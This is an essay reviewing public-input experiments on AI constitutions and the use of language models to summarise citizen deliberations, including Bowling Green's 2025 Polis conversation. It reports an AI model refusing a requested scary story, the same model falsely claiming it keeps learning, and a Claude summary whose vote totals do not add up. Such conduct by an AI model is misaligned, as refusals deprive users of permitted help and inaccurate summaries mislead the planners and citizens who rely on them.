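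The clearest result in the Public model's favour came from BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The Public model had lower bias scores on all nine social dimensions. The drop was especially large for disability, which may be because the public constitution has a principle on it. In their first account, the researchers described the overall difference as clear but small. On questions from American opinion surveys, the Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every political group, probably because it more often refused to give an opinion.

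None of these tests measured whether either model followed its constitution. Huang and colleagues acknowledged this and offered sample conversations instead, using prompts that two of them had written to bring out differences. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model declined to take a view. The Public model did less well in other examples. It refused to tell a scary story the user had requested, in line with a principle favouring the "least scary" response. When asked whether it could learn new things, it said it was designed to learn and improve continuously. That answer fits a principle about learning from mistakes, but it is wrong for a model whose training has ended, and it conflicts with several principles about truthfulness.

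The researchers also used the same training prompts for both models, which they later called "likely a mistake". Anthropic had not chosen those prompts with the public's rules in mind, so some principles may have had few relevant examples. The experiment showed that a public constitution could be used to train a working model with lower bias scores, but it is still unknown whether that model did what the public had asked.

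### What the companies did next

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic used one clause from the experiment's 75 principles to train a deployed model. Anthropic had added a principle on respect for disability rights, which its own writers had left out, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, and it credited the public input project.

Anthropic has since replaced the list of principles with a long document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which it calls the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. Anthropic credits people inside and outside the company, as well as several Claude models, with contributing. External experts also gave feedback, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*. These accounts describe expert consultation but no public vote. Anthropic does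 still ask people for their views on a large scale. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) drew on responses from 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about what they wanted from AI, but those users did not draft or vote on rules.

OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment team in January 2024 to build public input into its models. VentureBeat asked whether the team was more than a publicity stunt in *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR*. The team had two members at the time. One member, Tyna Eloundou, admitted that many would call the project a "moonshot".

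Its main published result came in August 2025 and was about the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

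The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. OpenAI notes that the ranking model's earlier training included data on human preferences. Its rankings could therefore match people's because of that training, even where the Model Spec gives little guidance.

OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes, some proposed by a researcher and others by a language model. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Participants did not read the Model Spec as part of the study or see the final proposals. They also did not exchange opinions or decide on an outcome, so the study doesn't meet OpenAI's 2023 definition of a democratic process. It was closer to a survey, although its results went unusually directly to the people who write the rules.

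### Consultation without power

Critics doubted from the start that the companies were offering much democracy. *There's a model for democratizing AI* explains a decision not to apply for a grant, made partly from a suspicion that OpenAI had a different idea of a good democratic process. It also argues that much of the debate has a very limited understanding of what democracy is for. OpenAI had itself warned applicants against "participation washing", which means using public involvement to make a decision look more legitimate than it is.

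Ovadya and colleagues make the objection more precise with a scale of how much power an organisation has given up:

- **Level 0:** the organisation decides alone.
- **Level 1:** a public process informs the decision.
- **Level 2:** the public process produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it under rules set beforehand.
- **Level 3:** the decision is binding.
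- **Level 4:** binding processes start automatically under agreed conditions.
- **Level 5:** democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes.

These critics place Collective Constitutional AI at Level 1, and by their definitions OpenAI's 2025 study is also Level 1. Several of them, including Flynn Devine of Recursive Public, had worked on the grant projects.

The organisers never claimed to have transferred power. Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* calls the experiment a success but "necessarily imperfect", and says the process mattered more than the resulting model. Huang and colleagues warn that such work could distract from public input into how AI companies are run. They also argue that the process was fair in one important respect, because every participant had an equal chance to propose and vote. That equality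 is valuable, but it applied only to the middle of the process, since the organisers chose the seeds, removed three quarters of the statements and set the cut-off.

A better defence is that binding votes would have been premature. Ovadya and colleagues themselves warn that an organisation can bind itself to a bad decision if the participants are uninformed or unrepresentative. Recursive Public's international sample would have been a poor basis for binding rules, and Anthropic's participants voted on principles without seeing how a model would apply them.

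But companies also have reasons to stop at consultation. In the 2024 public talk *Collective Alignment*, Teddy Lee of OpenAI's Collective Alignment team said that no small group could be trusted to make the best choices for humanity. He added that models closer to public wishes might spare the company harsher laws and sell better in local markets. OpenAI can gain both advantages by consulting the public, without giving up any decisions.

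The next step doesn't require better technology. Ovadya and colleagues say that Anthropic's experiment could have reached Level 2 if the company had fixed its rules for merging, rewording and accepting statements in advance. Devine and colleagues made a similarly modest proposal to OpenAI, which was to bring together a few communities to consider one concrete company decision and give them some power over it.

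## Whether automatic summaries represent the participants

The Recursive Public pilot contains an early example of a fluent summary with numbers that do not add up. Devine and colleagues gave Claude the youth cohort's Polis conversation, on whether an AI's answers should change with local law and culture. They asked it to group the statements and analyse how far participants agreed with each group. Claude returned three themes:

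| Theme | Statements | Agree votes | Disagree votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should follow universal principles | 25 | 281 | 86 |
| AI should adapt to local context | 17 | 255 | 104 |
| AI should be carefully regulated | 12 | 186 | 13 |
| Total | 54 | 722 | 203 |

Beneath its table, the summary quotes individual statements with their votes. The statement that ChatGPT should give different answers on women's rights in different countries drew 207 disagree votes, more than the 203 listed for all 54 statements. Adding the disagree votes on following a country's laws (195) and reflecting religious traditions (106) brings the count to 508. The listed totals therefore cannot be sums of the votes on those statements, and Devine and colleagues don't explain what else they might be. The summary also says that universal principles had the most consensus, but by its own figures, 77% of the votes on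 that theme were agree votes, compared with 93% for regulation.

Devine and colleagues had analysts write their own summaries, partly to check Claude's, and found "strong alignment". Claude and the analysts reached the same broad conclusion, that the group was divided between universal rules and local adaptation. But comparing broad conclusions won't catch a faulty table. The team thought the models could already produce summaries at least as good as its example, and expected concerns about trust and familiarity to slow the adoption of such summaries, but the table is a more basic reason for regulators to hesitate.

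In the same pilot, Talk to the City proposed similar labels for two clusters, which did not show that one expressed worry about AI and the other hope. The first, "AI and Environmental Sustainability", was mostly about the energy and waste that AI itself produces. The second, "AI in Environmental Sustainability and Conservation", was about using AI to fight problems such as poaching and deforestation. An analyst had to study the wording of the statements to find the difference, and the team renamed the clusters "Conservationism" and "Techno-environmentalism".

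### Who the summaries leave out

The 2023 experiments had no independent measure of whether a summary represented the participants. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* provided one in October 2025. Researchers put each of ten questions, on subjects such as tariffs and tipping, to 300 Americans and collected 3,000 written opinions. Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, summarised samples of these. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including representativeness, or how far the summary captured their opinion.

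The researchers then trained a small model on these ratings to predict how a person with a given opinion would score a given summary. They used it to compare 18 language models on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 Mini scored highest overall, at 0.62, and Qwen3-0.6B scored lowest, at 0.55. One point on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 on this one, so the two models were only about half a point apart on the raters' scale.

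Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. The researchers see this as a failure to use larger inputs. The result can also be read more favourably. The judge scored each summary only against the opinions that went into it, so a summary of 300 opinions suited the average contributor about as well as a summary of 100 did. However, an average can hide the people whom the summary suits badly.

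The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. Summaries represented those who said yes less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariff policy and by about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. The researchers also used embeddings to pick out unusual opinions, such as the idea that tariffs help restart conversations about race. For these opinions, the gaps averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. These gaps are about a sixth to two thirds of a point on the raters' scale. Randomly chosen sets of opinions differed by only 0.001 to 0.002.

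The two methods mostly picked out different people, with an overlap below 10%. Many who felt they were in a minority had written something quite ordinary, for instance that they needed more data before judging the tariffs. People with unusual arguments often didn't realise this. Either kind of minority may not form an opinion group on Polis, so group-aware consensus would not necessarily protect them.

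All these gaps depend on the trained judge, whose scores correlated with people's at only about 0.48. The random comparison rules out group size as the cause, but the judge may give low scores to hesitant or odd opinions whatever the summary contains. The direction of the gaps is still plausible, and *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) also warns that models overweight majority views when nobody controls the mix of opinions they receive.

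General-purpose language models were worse judges, and their ratings never correlated with human ratings above 0.4. This casts doubt on the 2023 proposal to have a model check how well a summary covers each statement. Checking whether a summary contains a particular point should be easier than predicting how well the person who made it will feel represented, and individual ratings are noisy. But organisers should still test such a checker against human judgements before they rely on it.

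How much space a summary should give a minority depends partly on its purpose. In one of its tests, *WARP* (2026) used a standard of fairness under which giving a 10% minority and a 70% majority equal weight is misleading. A summary should mention the rare view without making it look common. That standard suits a council that wants to know how many residents support a new road. A council looking for objections it has overlooked needs the rare views, even if they get more space than their share of participants justifies. A Polis summary can serve both purposes if it shows the votes next to the text.

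### Slant and invented content

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes inclusion bias, where summaries systematically leave out certain groups, from hallucination bias, where they contain invented or misattributed content. It cites a study in which small early models favoured left-of-centre positions when summarising opinions from social media.

Most of the evidence on newer models comes from summaries of news, and the direction of the slant depends on the model. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) asked four models for neutral summaries of 1,018 political news reports. Gemini's summaries tended to the right of the others and GPT's slightly to the left. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left, centre and right-leaning articles, so an unbiased summary would contain about a third of each. Llama-3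 models produced 50% to 56% right-leaning content, while the smaller Qwen2.5 models produced 44% to 54% left-leaning content. The largest Qwen2.5 model shifted to the centre-right, so an organiser can't assume that a bigger model from the same family has the same slant, or less of it.

Tests of summaries in AI-powered web browsers were more encouraging. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones received less slanted summaries, and 95% of neutral articles received neutral ones. Reducing slant helps news readers, but it could do harm in a deliberation, because a summary that makes an opinion group's beliefs sound more moderate misrepresents the group.

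Links back to the original text make invented content easier to catch. Talk to the City now attaches quotations to its claims, and *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a similar approach for 4,325 responses to a European Union consultation on digital fairness. Polis's developers have been building an experimental report generator in which each clause should cite one to five statements. They ask reviewers to compare every claim of consensus with the votes of all groups, and to look for reported disagreements where the votes show agreement. A reviewer making these comparisons would probably have noticed the totals in Claude's 2023 table.

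Another approach selects participants' own statements word for word, so nothing is invented. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) discusses a rule called justified representation. Suppose 7,000 people take part and a report has room for seven statements. If any 1,000 of them all support the same statement, at least one of those 1,000 must support something in the report. Two very popular statements might satisfy the rule on their own, leaving the other five unconstrained, so researchers have also developed a stricter version that balances how many people each statement represents. However, a list of selected statements cannot explain how participants' views fit together.

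### What is lost when nobody answers back

Some critics would object even to an accurate summary. They value deliberation because people give each other reasons and may change their minds, whereas a summary gives participants a finished text. Connor argues that language models can create "illusions of consensus", in which people accept a statement too general to act on. As evidence, Connor compares the statements Claude drafted for Bowling Green with the ten with the highest ratio of agree to disagree votes among residents in 2018. Residents had voted 143 to 4 for a statement that too many developers with a financial interest were "calling the shots", and 509 to 23 that officials connected to a project should not vote on it. Claude's drafts had nothing about conflicts of interest. Several said what "we" should do, while residents had mostly made demands of the local government.

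The comparison is informative, but Claude worked only from its own vague summary. A model given all the statements and votes might have done better.

*Rules Before Oracles* (2026) argues that a model may help people express an argument if they can see and contest the result, but should not decide which arguments others encounter unless those readers can check the reasons for the choice. Lazar and Manuali, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Using LLMs to enhance democracy*, want to keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions. They think the models could instead strengthen the informal public sphere, where people seek information and hold leaders to account.

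Defenders of summaries reply that large conversations need them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that models can do the work of the trained teams who would otherwise read and condense thousands of contributions, at little extra cost per participant, but concedes that keeping minority views intact is difficult. The Carnegie Endowment calls AI a partial solution to the trade-off between the size and the depth of a deliberation. The objection also applies poorly to Polis, which never allowed replies. A summary takes no discussion away from Polis users, and it may be the only way they learn what thousands of others wrote. The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, says in *Criticisms of the Methodology* that it is reasonable to ask whether Polis surveys opinion or develops consensus.

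Another option is to let people respond to the summary. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a language model system for small groups, drafts a statement from the members' opinions and revises it after they criticize it in writing. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the revisions incorporated criticism from minorities. This answers much of the objection, because people can reject a text that misrepresents them. But the evidence comes from small groups, and it is hard to see how thousands of people could revise one text together. The same review describes a German study in which 1,850 people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. They had not seen any AI output, so experience with it may reduce or increase their reluctance.

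Deliberation works badly when AI agents replace the people. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, reviewed 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. The discussions were as respectful and well argued as human ones, but the agents' initial views were only about a third as diverse as those of human participants. The discussions also moved the agents' views further apart, whereas human deliberation tends to bring views closer together. Flechtner concludes that language models can support human reasoning but should not count as deliberators.

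A fair test of machine summaries would compare them with human summaries, which also have faults. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) compared short machine-written statements with the press releases of six Swiss parties on 12 legislative projects. The machine-written statements generally covered more of the range of opinion within each party. But the comparison favors them, because parties write press releases to look united, and because the opinions came from AI agents standing in for the lawmakers.

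Good summaries may also make people feel more heard by their local government without changing how much power they think they have. In *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle used a tool that summarises comments from council meetings and cites the originals. The share who felt that local government heard their voice rose from 28% to 46%, but participants' belief that speakers influence the council barely changed.

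### Bowling Green, 2025

In 2025, Bowling Green held a much larger conversation than the 2018 one that supplied the data for the 2023 tests. Warren County, which includes the city, wanted ideas for a plan up to 2050. Between 14 February and 17 March, 7,890 residents cast 1,034,868 votes on Polis, according to the official report, Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered*. The broadcaster PBS put participation at about 10% of the city's residents, up from about 3% in 2018. Doug Gorman, the head of the county government, told PBS that a town hall meeting on a contentious topic might draw 23 people, 20 of them unhappy.

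Jigsaw, a unit of Google, supplied Sensemaker, a tool that uses Google's Gemini models to find topics, sort statements into them and summarise the statements and votes. The county's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) describes the report the tool produced in Bowling Green, which had 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Google Cloud reports in *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* that the tool saved 28 days of work on average. That is a vendor's figure, but the work would certainly have been slow by hand.

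Moderation still shaped what people voted on. Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050* that residents had submitted about 5,500 statements by early March, of which nearly 3,500 remained after moderation. Most of the removals were for redundancy, although Polis's makers had advised in 2023 removing only abuse.

The final list had 3,940 statements. The average participant cast 131 votes, which is a lot for Polis but covers only 3% of the list. For most residents, the summary was the only practical way to learn what was in the rest.

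Gorman welcomed "a lot of consensus" in the results of *What Could BG Be?* and told the Bowling Green Daily News that redeveloping the riverfront had over 80% positive feedback. But broad agreement is normal on Polis. In the conversations Gelauff studied, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author drew more agreement than disagreement. The organisers stored no demographic data, so nobody can check how well the participants matched the county.

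The machine-written topic summaries were so cautiously worded that they conveyed little. The education summary mentions "K-12 curriculum enhancements and school choice" but not what residents wanted done about either. None of the 12 summaries gives a vote count or describes a disagreement. Other parts of the report show votes, and the organisers published the full data.

The summary on equity and inclusion omits at least one subject that residents raised, LGBTQ+ support, though it mentions racial equity, accessibility and economic empowerment. The report lists 21 ideas about LGBTQ+ support, the same number as for racial equity, and 18 each for accessibility and economic empowerment. In 2018 the two opinion groups had disagreed over a fairness ordinance, and Horowitz listed such an ordinance among the subjects residents raised in 2025. One omission does not prove systematic bias, and the summary's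 phrase "a welcoming and inclusive community" may have been meant to cover LGBTQ+ support. But a planner who read only the summary would not know that residents had raised the subject. The report includes advice to verify its conclusions before using them to make decisions.
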